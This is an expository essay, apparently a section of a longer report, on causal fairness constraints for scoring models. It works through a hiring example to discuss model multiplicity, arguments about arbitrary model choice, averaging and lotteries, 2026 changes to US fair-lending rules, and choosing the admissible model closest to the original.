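The formula 1.5 − 2A + C + M passes the individual requirement because the hiring example does not meet Nilforoshan and colleagues' condition, which fails when changing the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same constant. In their appendix, they explain the difference using a process that repeatedly switches a person's group, each time drawing one of the profiles the person might have had. A fair policy must treat alike all the profiles among which this process keeps moving. In the hiring example, a woman with M = 3 becomes a man with M = 5 and then a woman with M = 3 again. Only those two profiles need the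 same score, so the company can still reward qualifications. If the effect of sex instead varied randomly from person to person, the process would eventually reach every level of qualifications.

Even slight variation is enough. Suppose the noise term in a person's qualifications would be U₀ as a woman and U₁ as a man, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation ρ. A woman whose qualifications are u points above the average for women of her age would, as a man, be expected to exceed the men's average by only ρu. Under a + αA + cC + mM, her expected score would change by

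α + 2m − m(1 − ρ)u

This is zero for every u only if ρ = 1 or m = 0. With a correlation of 0.99, the company would have to ignore qualifications completely, while the average constraint, α + 2m = 0, would not change.

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which this seems plainly too strict. Interviewers rate applicants for a medical job, and the ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so there is no systematic bias. But each applicant would have received a somewhat different rating as a member of the other group. If the path through the ratings is forbidden, the results of Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that a fair employer could not use the ratings at all.

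The theorem does not apply to constraints that average over applicants with different data, as Nabi and Shpitser's does. Such constraints leave more policies to choose from, though often not good ones. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that if the college requires a zero effect within each of several broad classes of applicants, then under mild conditions, for almost every distribution of applicants, each fair policy is worse than some unfair one in the view of everyone who values graduation and is neutral or favorable towards diversity. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, dropping the constraint made it possible to increase both the number of graduates and the number of students from the disadvantaged group.

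### Policies that pass and still look unfair

Other causal constraints exclude too few policies. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and on hours worked. Future parental leave reduces hours, and the employer can partly predict it from an applicant's age and gender. If parental leave is the protected attribute, every hiring policy based on the application satisfies counterfactual and interventional fairness, because taking leave later cannot affect the application. Both constraints therefore allow the employer to reject applicants it expects to take leave.

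A similar problem arises when the protected attribute and a feature share a common cause. In another example, interviewers give one group higher ratings. If group membership causes the difference, a constraint can forbid that path. If a common cause produces the same data, there is no path to forbid, and an employer can keep using the ratings unadjusted.

The COMPAS analysis by Rho and colleagues gives a real example. The graph they inferred has no causal path from race to the risk score, so the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet they estimate that African-American defendants are 23 to 28 percentage points more likely to receive a high score, entirely through common causes. They argue that such an effect should still count as unfair. A company could also forbid effects of this kind, but that would change nothing in the hiring example, where sex and age are independent.

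Jørgensen and colleagues also recall a familiar objection to demographic parity, a non-causal rule that requires equal acceptance rates across groups. An employer can satisfy the rule by picking the least qualified members of a disadvantaged group. Constraints on average effects have the same weakness. In the hiring example, suppose U is symmetric around zero and the company hires men whose U is above 1 and women whose U is below −1. Sex then has no effect on the chance of being hired at any given age. Requiring a zero effect for every person would exclude this policy, but not the score 1.5 − (M − 2A), which favors the least qualified applicants of both sexes.

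Jørgensen and colleagues propose putting the fairness requirement on the employer's objective. Under that objective, someone who already knew the features that legitimately matter, such as the quality of an applicant's future work, should gain nothing by also learning the protected attribute. In the parental-leave case, the employer could count hours worked relative to the average for people with the same leave status. But many objectives meet this requirement, including one that scores all decisions equally, so the employer still has to choose, now among objectives rather than models. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the objective closest to the original.

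Constraints on the effects of sex cannot determine the weight of age in the hiring example. They restrict how the score changes when sex changes, and a score based only on age does not change at all. As long as everyone agrees that sex does not affect C, every score computed from C alone meets even the strictest of these constraints. The constraints that let the company use qualifications don't determine the weight of qualifications either, and the constraints that do determine it set it to zero.

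## Whether the remaining choice needs a justification

The company in the hiring example still has to set the weights of age and of sex-adjusted qualifications, and the fairness constraint does not help it choose them. It could look for a further reason to prefer some weights over others, or it could keep whichever formula its software returned first. If it simply keeps the first formula, does an applicant rejected under that formula have a legitimate complaint?

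### The argument from arbitrariness

The argument that the company needs a reason runs as follows:

1. Admissible models treat some people differently. P gets the job under 1.5 − 2A + C + M, and Q gets it under 1.5 + 2C.
2. The constraint favors neither model, because both remove the forbidden effect completely.
3. A person's prospects should not depend on an arbitrary contingency, such as which formula an analyst happened to try first.
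4. The company therefore needs a reason from outside the constraint for the model it uses.

Whether models treat people differently is an empirical matter. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, mention two credit-scoring models, one that relies on gender and another that relies on income and tax payments. Both reach the same decision about every applicant, so the choice between them doesn't affect who gets a loan.

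The company may also already have a good reason for its choice. Of its three admissible formulas, 1.5 − 2A + C + M predicts the managers' ratings best, so a company that wants accurate predictions will choose it. This reason comes from outside the constraint, as the argument requires, but it is only as good as the ratings.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about arbitrary contingencies, which Tang and colleagues take from the political philosopher John Rawls. Their refitted models gave different weights to a link that nobody had objected to. They argue that leaving the choice among those weights unexplained violates Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which says that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, free from the influence of "arbitrary contingencies".

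Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls wrote his principles for the main institutions of a society. They defend extending the principles to automated decision-making by describing it as "a microcosm of social institutions". That description is easier to accept for a score that a whole industry uses than for one employer's spreadsheet. Rawls also applied fair equality of opportunity to "offices and positions", as the forum post *Towards Just AI Systems* words it, so this principle fits hiring better than lending or bail.

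Rawls's principle is also weaker than the claim Tang and colleagues need, which is that a person's prospects should not vary across the models a company might equally well have chosen. That claim may be true, but the principle doesn't imply it, because the principle compares people with equal talent under one set of rules. In the hiring example, every admissible linear model gives the same score to any two applicants with the same C and the same M − 2A. If those two quantities describe an applicant's talent, each model satisfies the principle by itself, and P and Q, who differ in both, cannot appeal to it.

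### Whether an arbitrary choice wrongs anyone

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. They argue that a rejected applicant who calls an algorithmic decision arbitrary most plausibly means that the employer's method serves the employer's own aims badly. The applicant can hardly mean that the employer followed no rule, since an algorithm is a rule. But a complaint about inefficiency presupposes that employers owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. On their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces may be foolish but does not wrong the people excluded.

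An applicant might reply that employers should at least treat like cases alike. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. Suppose a short woman and a tall man are equally good at making widgets, and an algorithm for finding widget makers selects only her. The algorithm is then worse at its task than it could be, so the applicant's objection is the same complaint about inefficiency.

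They allow exceptions. In criminal justice the stakes create a duty of accuracy, and an employer who announces its criteria may owe something to applicants who relied on them. Similarly, a company that publishes its fairness constraint has arguably promised that sex will not affect the score, but it keeps that promise whichever admissible model it chooses.

Creel and Hellman worry about arbitrary rules applied at scale. More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same automated candidate screener, so an applicant whom it misjudges may be rejected by many of them. Using competing vendors may not help, because algorithms trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Being shut out of a large part of the job market is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. In the hiring example, if every employer bought a scoring tool that always produced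 1.5 + 2C, P would lose to Q everywhere. If employers used a mixture of admissible models, P and Q would each get some offers.

Black and colleagues are less willing to excuse the isolated case. They ask why an applicant must accept being refused a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. They call the lack of an answer a "crisis in justifiability" and cite legal scholars who want protections inspired by due process even where no single algorithm dominates. The question is fair, but it does not show that the applicant should have received the loan. When there is only one job, every model rejects someone, and P has the same complaint about 1.5 + 2C as Q has about 1.5 − 2A + C + M, so each can at most demand an explanation.

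The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose argument Black and colleagues summarize, concludes that nobody is entitled to one particular model out of several equally accurate ones. In her view, an employer may therefore choose the model with the smallest disparity between groups, and a person who would have done better under another model has not lost anything they were entitled to.

For a single private employer with several equally good models, this seems right, and the claim about arbitrary contingencies looks too strong. A more modest reason to ask the employer to explain its choice is that an unexplained choice can hide a bad motive. A manager who dislikes older applicants could give age a small or negative weight, and the formula would still pass any test for the effect of sex. Black and colleagues warn that developers who leave their criteria implicit could mask intentional discrimination.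 Creel and Hellman accept that demands for rational decisions sometimes expose illegitimate motives, though they take no position on whether this works for algorithms.

### How often near-equivalent models disagree

The choice matters more if it changes the outcome for many people. One common measure of this, ambiguity, is the proportion of people whose decision differs across a set of nearly equivalent models.

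Suppose C and U in the hiring example are normally distributed with variance 1, and the company hires the top half of applicants. The formulas 1.5 + 2C and 1.5 − 2A + C + M then disagree about 15% of the applicants. Across all admissible linear formulas that give neither age nor adjusted qualifications a negative weight, the ambiguity is 25%.

These figures can mislead when places are scarce. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) therefore also counts how many of the people selected by a baseline model would be left out by some other near-optimal model. If the company hires just the top tenth, the same two formulas disagree about only 6% of all applicants, but about a third of the people hired under one formula would not be hired under the other. The paper also found, using health care data, that the choice of what to predict can affect selection considerably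 more than the choice among near-optimal models of one target. An employer faces that choice too if it could reasonably predict either managers' ratings or sales.

Long, Hsu and colleagues found in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) that a fairness constraint can increase disagreement among models, even though it rules some models out. Using two education datasets and a US census dataset on income, they trained ten versions of each baseline model, changing only the random seed, and then applied standard fairness interventions to every version. When the task was to predict students' performance, the original models mostly agreed. After the intervention, predictions were consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

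On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, the interventions cut the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the three methods, the most variable half of the scores varied much more across models than the most variable half had before the intervention, a change that neither measure captures. This increase is not inevitable, since the third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

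One reason is that limits on error rates can leave several separate regions of permitted models. Long and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier accepts everyone above a threshold. The single most accurate threshold violates the fairness limit, and two different thresholds tie for best among those that satisfy it. They also prove that perfect group fairness does not limit how much models can disagree. For example, just over a hundred models could each be wrong about a different 1% of people, with the errors spread evenly across groups. Every model would be 99% accurate and equally accurate for each group, yet everybody would get a wrong answer from at least one of them.

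More recent evidence is less alarming. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. From data on 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. The models' weights varied widely, but two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff. By Singh and Castillo's formula, agreement in a large set of models that are each wrong 30% of the time could in theory be as low as 58%. They suggest that their extra requirements, which included a ban on raising a person's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation, may have increased agreement.

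Most of this research, including both of these studies, uses statistical fairness criteria such as equal error rates, so its figures do not apply to path-specific constraints. Tang and colleagues compared decisions under path-specific constraints, using simulated data. They looked for people whom every model rejected or every model accepted as the number of places varied. The disadvantaged group was overrepresented among those rejected by every model and underrepresented among those accepted by every model. However, their comparison included an unconstrained model, so it does not show how often admissible models disagree.

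### Averaging, abstaining and drawing lots

A company can also average the scores of many models instead of picking one, as Long and colleagues recommend. They prove that the chance of two such averages differing noticeably for a given person falls exponentially with the number of models in each. In their experiments, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on an American high school dataset brought the variation back to its level before the fairness intervention.

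Averaging suits path-specific constraints well because an average of models that satisfy a limit on the average effect always satisfies it too. Long and colleagues cannot guarantee the same for a limit on error rates, though it held in their experiments. It is harder to decide which models to average. Random seeds produce a natural population of models, whereas the company's three formulas came from three different ideas about how to remove an effect. An equal average of the three gives P a score of 2.5 and Q about 3.2, but if the company leaves out 1.5 + 2C, both score 3.

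The computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert proposed an algorithm that makes conflicting models converge, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines how it performs. If two models give a sizable group different predictions, they can't both match the group's average outcome. The algorithm corrects the one that fits worse, and repeats this until the models nearly agree. It would move 1.5 + 2C toward 1.5 − 2A + C + M, because the second formula already matches the average rating at every combination of C and M − 2A. This resolves the conflict, but only by using accuracy as the reason for choosing.

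Another response is to make no prediction where the evidence is too weak, as the Bayesian method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) does. Its accuracy was 77.6% on the COMPAS cases it decided, while three other models scored between 67.4% and 68.7% on the same cases. Someone still has to decide about the other defendants. If the hiring company abstained whenever admissible models conflict, it would almost always abstain, because for any two applicants who differ in C or M − 2A, some admissible formula can reverse their ranking. The company would have to narrow the set of admissible models before abstaining became practical.

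Creel and Hellman prefer randomness. A firm would keep several good classifiers and draw one at random for each decision, so that no qualified person fails everywhere. Rawls's work offers some support for this, since he uses a series of fair bets as his standard example of a procedure whose result is fair whatever it turns out to be. Black and colleagues distinguish such a lottery from an arbitrary choice, which a developer may make without noticing. A firm that uses a lottery has decided to leave the matter to chance and can explain why.

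Choosing a formula at random still requires setting the odds. A coin toss between 1.5 + 2C and 1.5 − 2A + C + M gives P and Q an equal chance. A draw from all three formulas gives Q a two-thirds chance, only because two of the three rely on age alone. Singh and Castillo also note that the people involved often dislike randomization.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, so that someone is classified as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies them that way. On the test data, this method wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for models trained for accuracy without the search for smaller error-rate gaps. It missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the other models. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favor the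 defendant.

The proposal works less well for jobs than for leniency toward prisoners, because hiring one applicant uses up a place that another could have had. The proposal can also break a path-specific constraint. If C averages zero, sex has no average effect on either of the scores 1.5 + C + A·C and 1.5 + C − A·C. But giving everyone the higher of the two produces 1.5 + C for women and 1.5 + C + |C| for men, so men gain on average.

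### The less discriminatory alternative

American discrimination law has offered a reason to prefer one adequate model to another. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a business need does not excuse a practice that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. Black and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on lenders to search among equally accurate models for the least discriminatory one. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of equally accurate models and concluded that developers need to look deliberately for the fair ones.

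How much this helps with path-specific underdetermination depends on which paths are forbidden. In the hiring example, each of the three admissible formulas gives women and men the same distribution of scores, so none is less discriminatory than the others with respect to sex. The doctrine can distinguish between admissible formulas if the company forbids only the direct path. Then 0.25 + 0.75C + 1.25M is admissible, with a mean squared error of 1.125, but men score 2.5 points higher on average. The formula 1.5 + 2C removes that gap but raises the error to 4.25. Many formulas between these two have a smaller gap than the first and a smaller error than the second. The company would have to consider whether one of them would serve its needs as well as the most accurate formula does.

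The federal rule for lenders changed in 2026. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had required that a lender be unable to meet its need as well "by means that are less disparate in their impact" (quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a claim of credit discrimination under the regulation now requires proof that a business intentionally treats people differently.

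Disparate-impact liability remained in force under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the rule came out, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advised lenders. Congress wrote a similar test for employers into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an amendment to Regulation B does not change that statute.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued the CFPB over the lending rule in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the rule stands, a lender may still choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act will not require it to.

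## Choosing the model closest to the original

A company that wants a reason for its choice can follow the rule of minimal deviation, which selects the admissible model that changes the original least. In the hiring example, this model keeps the unconstrained formula's weights for age and sex-adjusted qualifications and corrects only for sex, which turns A + C + M into 1.5 − 2A + C + M. The company gets this model if it measures change by the mean squared difference in scores, but other measures can lead to other models.

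### The nearest fair world

An early version of the idea changed the data instead of the model. Zhang, Wu and Wu's *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2016) proposed an algorithm that modifies historical records to remove the forbidden effects while keeping the data useful for prediction. They argued that a model trained on the modified records would not discriminate. Nabi and Shpitser objected that new applicants still come from the unmodified world, so repairing the training data does not guarantee that the model will treat them fairly.

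Nabi and Shpitser's own rule applies to the whole distribution of the data, which covers people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. Let p be the observed distribution and q an alternative to it. The fair world is the q that solves

minimise KL(p‖q), subject to ε₁ ≤ PSE(q) ≤ ε₂

Here PSE(q) is the forbidden effect under q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) · log[p(z) / q(z)]

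The sum runs over every possible record z. The logarithm measures how much more probable a record is under p than under q, and the divergence is the average of this logarithm over records drawn from p. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if a company hires 10% of applicants under p and 1% under q, the divergence between the two hiring rates is 0.14.

Since nobody knows p exactly, Nabi and Shpitser approximate the solution by constrained maximum likelihood. The further q is from p, the lower the average log-probability q assigns to data drawn from p. In a large sample, the admissible distribution that makes the data most probable is therefore also the closest to p, at least among those the chosen model family can represent.

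*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extends the rule to several constraints at once. Its example is a child-abuse hotline whose screeners decide which calls lead to a visit from a caseworker. Race should not directly affect that decision, and it should not affect whether the child is later separated from the family, either directly or through the screener's decision. Among the distributions in which all of these effects are absent, the fair world is the one closest to the original. The agency then looks for the decision rule with the best expected outcome in that world.

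"Fair world" is a generous name for the closest model that satisfies the constraint, because that model can contain two effects of sex that cancel out. Suppose the noise terms in the hiring example are normal with variance 1, and both equations may change. In the closest model where sex has no total effect on the rating, being a man still adds 0.5 points of qualifications. This would raise a man's rating by 0.68 points, but the managers deduct 0.68 points from every man. A model without either effect fits the data slightly worse.

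A distribution close to p also need not give predictions close to the original ones. Nabi and Shpitser average over fair-world qualifications because they see no unique way to work out what a real applicant's would have been. In the hiring example, this averaging leads to the formula 1.5 + 2C, and Q gets the job, whereas P gets it under the admissible formula with scores closest to the original. Much of this difference comes from which parts of the data model may change.

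### The closest predictions

The calculation is simpler if only the prediction function f may change. Suppose the direct path is the only forbidden one, with men as group 1 and women as group 0. One can rewrite the mediation formula, now weighting each level of M by how common it is among women, as an average over the actual applicants, E[ωf], with these weights:

ω = P(M | A=0, C) / [P(A=1 | C) · P(M | A=1, C)] for men

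ω = −1 / P(A=0 | C) for women

A man's weight is large if his level of M is common among women but rare among men.

Let f0 be the original model and θ = E[ωf0] its direct effect. If the company subtracts a correction h from each score, the new effect is θ − E[ωh], so removing it requires E[ωh] = θ. Among all corrections that do this, we want the one with the smallest mean square, E[h²]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that

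(E[ωh])² ≤ E[ω²] · E[h²]

so E[h²] cannot be less than θ²/E[ω²]. It reaches this minimum only if h is a multiple of ω, and the constraint determines which multiple:

f* = f0 − ω · E[ωf0] / E[ω²]

Nabi and Benkeser derive this closed form with Lagrange multipliers, and their gradient D is the weight ω here. Their result also covers other sets of forbidden paths, with different weights.

If f0 is the best possible predictor under squared error, the closest admissible model is also the most accurate one. The mean squared error of any other f equals that of f0 plus E[(f − f0)²], so minimising this distance also minimises the error. The two goals differ if the original is a flawed model, such as an old scoring tool that gives qualifications too little weight. Staying close to the tool would preserve that mistake, which fitting the data would correct.

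The formula also shows that if the company accepts a remaining effect of ε, the correction is proportional to θ − ε. Removing half the effect therefore takes a quarter of the mean squared change needed to remove all of it. The closest model leaves as much of the effect as the tolerance allows, in the same direction as the original. If a company allows "at most 0.02 either way" and the original model favored men by more than that, the closest model will still favor men by 0.02.

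### Who bears the correction

This rule can distribute the correction unevenly. For example, a company uses only an applicant's sex and whether they have a degree (M = 1) to predict the probability that its managers would recommend them. Half the applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a degree. At both levels of education, a man's score is 0.1 higher than a woman's, so the direct effect of sex is 0.1.

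For men with a degree, the weight ω is 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5. For men without one it is 0.8/(0.5 × 0.2) = 8, and for all women it is −2. The mean of ω² is 8.5, so the closest model subtracts 0.1 × ω/8.5 from each score. The table compares this correction with two others that remove the effect.

| | Share of applicants | Weight ω | Closest model | Refit without sex | Equal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
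| Men with a degree | 40% | 0.5 | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.050 |
| Men without a degree | 10% | 8 | −0.094 | −0.080 | −0.050 |
| Women with a degree | 10% | −2 | +0.024 | +0.080 | +0.050 |
| Women without a degree | 40% | −2 | +0.024 | +0.020 | +0.050 |
| Remaining gap, with a degree | | | +0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining gap, without a degree | | | −0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared change | | | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |

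The closest model has an average direct effect of zero, but a woman with a degree still scores 0.071 less than a man with a degree. Among applicants without a degree, men now score 0.018 less than women. These gaps cancel because 80% of women have no degree, so the smaller gap counts four times as much. Men without a degree are a tenth of the applicants and account for three quarters of the total squared change. Their scores fall the most because there are few of them and they are the comparison group for most of the women, even though they did not benefit from the original bias more than other men did.

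Subtracting 0.05 from every man's score and adding 0.05 to every woman's removes the gap at both levels of education, but the mean squared change is about twice as large. Refitting the model without sex as an input also removes both gaps and changes the scores less than the equal shift does, but a degree then adds 0.06 more to the score than before, because the refitted model uses it partly as a proxy for sex.

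Rarer groups make the problem worse. If 2% of the men had no degree, the closest model would subtract 0.121 from each of their scores and leave almost everyone else's score alone. The mean squared change would fall to about an eighth of its previous value, but women with a degree would still score 0.096 less than men with a degree. The company could report an average direct effect of zero after changing little except the scores of 1% of its applicants.

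Nabi and Benkeser call this property a "blessing of positivity violations", where positivity means that the data contain comparable people from both groups. They acknowledge the drawback that the correction falls mostly on certain groups and hardly changes predictions for others. They suggest checking which groups lose most and considering constraints that apply at each level of the covariates. In the example, such constraints would exclude the closest model in the table, leaving the refit without sex as the closest.

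### What the correction has cost in accuracy

The early experiments on real data date from 2018. In Nabi and Shpitser's COMPAS experiment, the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and leaving out race lowered it by 3.8. This order is expected in theory, because the model without race is itself admissible and the best admissible model should predict at least as well.

In their other experiment, Nabi and Shpitser used the Adult dataset, which has records on 48,842 people, to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. They forbade the direct effect of sex and every effect through marital status. In the unconstrained model, the forbidden effect was an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would have been about three times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man. Keeping the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05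 lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. A model without sex as an input kept the 82% accuracy, but the effect through marital status remained.

Part of the ten-point loss comes from discarding information about each person rather than from the fairness constraint itself. The unconstrained model used marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer, while the constrained model averaged over all of these and predicted from sex, age and nationality alone. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi and colleagues avoid this averaging by fitting the model to past and new applicants together and treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing data. This uses more of the available information, but the company has to refit the model whenever a new applicant arrives.

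Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much a model's loss increases when direct effects, indirect effects and associations due to common causes are each removed. Because the increase depends on which effects the analyst has already removed, they average it over all possible orders. On the COMPAS data, removing the direct effect of race barely changed the model's performance. Removing the indirect effect, which runs through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, worsened performance by about 12% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. On US census data about salaries, removing the direct effect of sex reduced the pay gap most for each unit of lost accuracy. The performance lost by choosing the model closest to the original therefore depends heavily on which paths are forbidden, and the small loss in the 2018 COMPAS experiment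 is weak evidence about constraints on other paths.

A constraint can lower a policy's expected outcome as well as a model's accuracy. Nabi and colleagues simulated a two-stage decision problem in which the best unrestricted policy had an expected outcome of 7.2 and the best policy in the nearest fair world had one of 6.1. Both were better than the simulated decision-makers' 4.8. They then applied the method to COMPAS, treating a high risk score as a decision to detain the defendant. Under most assumptions about how bad it is to release someone who reoffends, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention but did not close it, because the constraint still allowed race to affect detention through prior convictions.

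These results assume that the analyst has estimated the forbidden effect correctly. Nabi and Shpitser recommended estimators that remain valid even if the model of the outcome is wrong. Nabi and Benkeser later tested this advice for their own correction, using 1,000 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes. When the outcome model was wrong, one of the recommended kinds of estimator left a forbidden effect in the predictions even in large samples, and the evidence on another was less clear. Two estimators that measured the effect in the model's own predictions did remove it. A plausible reason is that the effect in the recorded outcomes may differ from the effect in a badly fitted model's predictions, so subtracting the former leaves some effect in the predictions. None of the four estimators recovered the accuracy of the best admissible model.

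### Is closeness a good reason?

The main argument for minimal deviation is that the company has objected to only one effect. The rest of the original model contains information about who will do well in the job, and there is no reason to throw it away. Nabi and Shpitser defend their version in these terms. They want to use information as well as possible while keeping the result within the fair world.

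The rule also limits the analyst's discretion. If the company commits in advance to minimal deviation and a particular distance, an auditor can recompute the closest model and would notice if, for example, a manager had given age a negative weight.

The obvious objection is that a model shouldn't get credit for resembling the original distribution, which the company judged unfair. A defender can reply that the constraint has already removed the unfair part, so closeness applies only to what nobody has objected to. If the managers' ratings are biased against older applicants as well, the company should add a second constraint, and the model with minimal deviation will then satisfy both.

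This reply works for other biased effects but not for the overall level of the scores. Suppose the managers rated men correctly and marked every woman down by 3 points. The natural remedy is to add 3 points to each woman's score. If the managers had instead rated women correctly and marked every man up by 3 points, we would subtract 3 points from each man's score. Both remedies satisfy a constraint on the effect of sex, because it restricts only the difference between the groups.

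Minimal deviation decides between them by group size, changing the larger group's scores less. With equal numbers of men and women, it subtracts 1.5 points from men and adds 1.5 to women. If 90% of the applicants were men, it would subtract 0.3 from men and add 2.7 to women. The split doesn't depend on whom the managers misjudged. It doesn't affect the ranking of applicants in the hiring example, since the two remedies produce the same order, but it matters a great deal if the score determines pay or if the company hires everyone above a fixed threshold.

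Nabi and Benkeser prove that under squared error the corrections average zero, which they consider an advantage because the method introduces no net bias. But this also preserves the data's average. If discrimination lowered women's ratings without raising men's, that average was too low, and the closest model keeps it too low. A company that knows which group its managers misjudged should use that knowledge to set the average. If it doesn't know, keeping the old average is a defensible convention, though hardly a requirement of fairness.

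Choosing the closest model also doesn't determine what the constraint should be. Nabi and Shpitser suggest using the same method for affirmative action by requiring the effect of race along certain paths to exceed some positive amount, and then taking the closest distribution that meets this requirement. The people who set the constraint still have to decide which paths to include and how large the effect should be.

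### How the distance changes the model

Which admissible model is closest to the original depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the original probabilities in the example with degrees are 0.60 and 0.20 for men with and without a degree, and 0.50 and 0.10 for women with and without one. Only the prediction function may change. The next table shows the closest admissible model under each of four distance measures, calculated from these figures.

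| | Original | Squared error | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.600 |
| Men without a degree | 0.200 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| Women with a degree | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.552 | 0.546 | 0.500 |
| Women without a degree | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| Gap, with a degree | +0.100 | +0.071 | +0.035 | +0.043 | +0.100 |
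| Gap, without a degree | +0.100 | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.011 | −0.025 |

All four models have an average direct effect of zero. If the company interviews everyone whose score is above 0.11, then among applicants without a degree, the original model selects only the men. The squared-error and KL(q‖p) models select only the women, the KL(p‖q) model selects both, and the transport model selects neither.

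Squared error gives a change from 0.10 to 0.12 the same weight as a change from 0.50 to 0.52. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the first change more weight because that change alters the odds by a greater proportion. Minimizing the divergence therefore puts more of the correction on scores near the middle of the range, and women with a degree gain about twice as much as they do under squared error.

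The divergence is not symmetric, so reversing it gives yet another model. KL(p‖q) is infinite if q rules out something that happens under p, while KL(q‖p) is infinite if q allows something that never happens under p. In the earlier example with hiring rates of 10% and 1%, the reversed divergence is 0.07 instead of 0.14. The usual direction, KL(p‖q), is more practical because it is an average over the observed distribution, so an analyst can minimise it by maximum likelihood. KL(q‖p) is an average over the hypothetical fair world, from which nobody has data. This is a good reason for a statistician to prefer KL(p‖q), but it might seem irrelevant to an applicant without a degree.

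Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the distance it moves. With a yes-or-no outcome and fixed inputs, this is the average absolute change in the score. The smallest correction by this measure lowers the scores of men without a degree, the applicants with the largest weight, by 0.125 and changes no one else's. Transport can also account for the distance between outcomes, so that changing a rating from 4 to 5 counts as a smaller change than from 4 to 9. If the inputs could move too, the company would also have to decide how large a difference in years of experience equals the difference between having a degree and not having one.

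For the numerical ratings in the hiring example, the choice of measure can matter less. If the noise is normal with a constant variance and only the average rating may change, both divergences are proportional to the squared difference in predictions, so all three select the same model, 1.5 − 2A + C + M. Transport also selects it if it uses squared distance. With plain distance, however, infinitely many models tie for closest. For example, ratings change by an average of 1.5 points whether the company subtracts 3 points from every man, adds 3 points to every woman, subtracts 1.5 from every man and adds 1.5 to every woman, or subtracts 6 points from half of the men.

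A company can at least choose a distance that reflects how a change in the score affects people. If the score sets pay, one large cut is probably worse than several small ones with the same total, which is a reason to prefer squared error to the plain transport cost. The company might also give more weight to squared changes for badly paid employees if it thinks losing a point matters more for them than for well-paid ones.

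Once such weights are allowed, though, almost any correction can count as the closest. If a correction h removes the effect exactly, lowers every score with a positive ω and raises every score with a negative ω, then it is the closest one under a squared error with weights ω/h. For example, the equal shift of 0.05 in the first table becomes optimal if changes have a weight of 10 for men with a degree, 160 for men without one, and 40 for women. An employer who calls its model the closest one should therefore have to state the distance it used and defend that choice without appealing to the resulting model.

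## Which parts of the data model are allowed to change

Which model is closest to the original depends on both the choice of distance and which parts of the data model the company is willing to change. In the hiring example, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, P scores 4.5 if only the equation for ratings may change, but 1.5 if the equation for qualifications may change instead.

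### Four factors

The joint distribution of the data is a product of four factors:

p(C, A, M, Y) = p(C) · p(A | C) · p(M | A, C) · p(Y | A, M, C)

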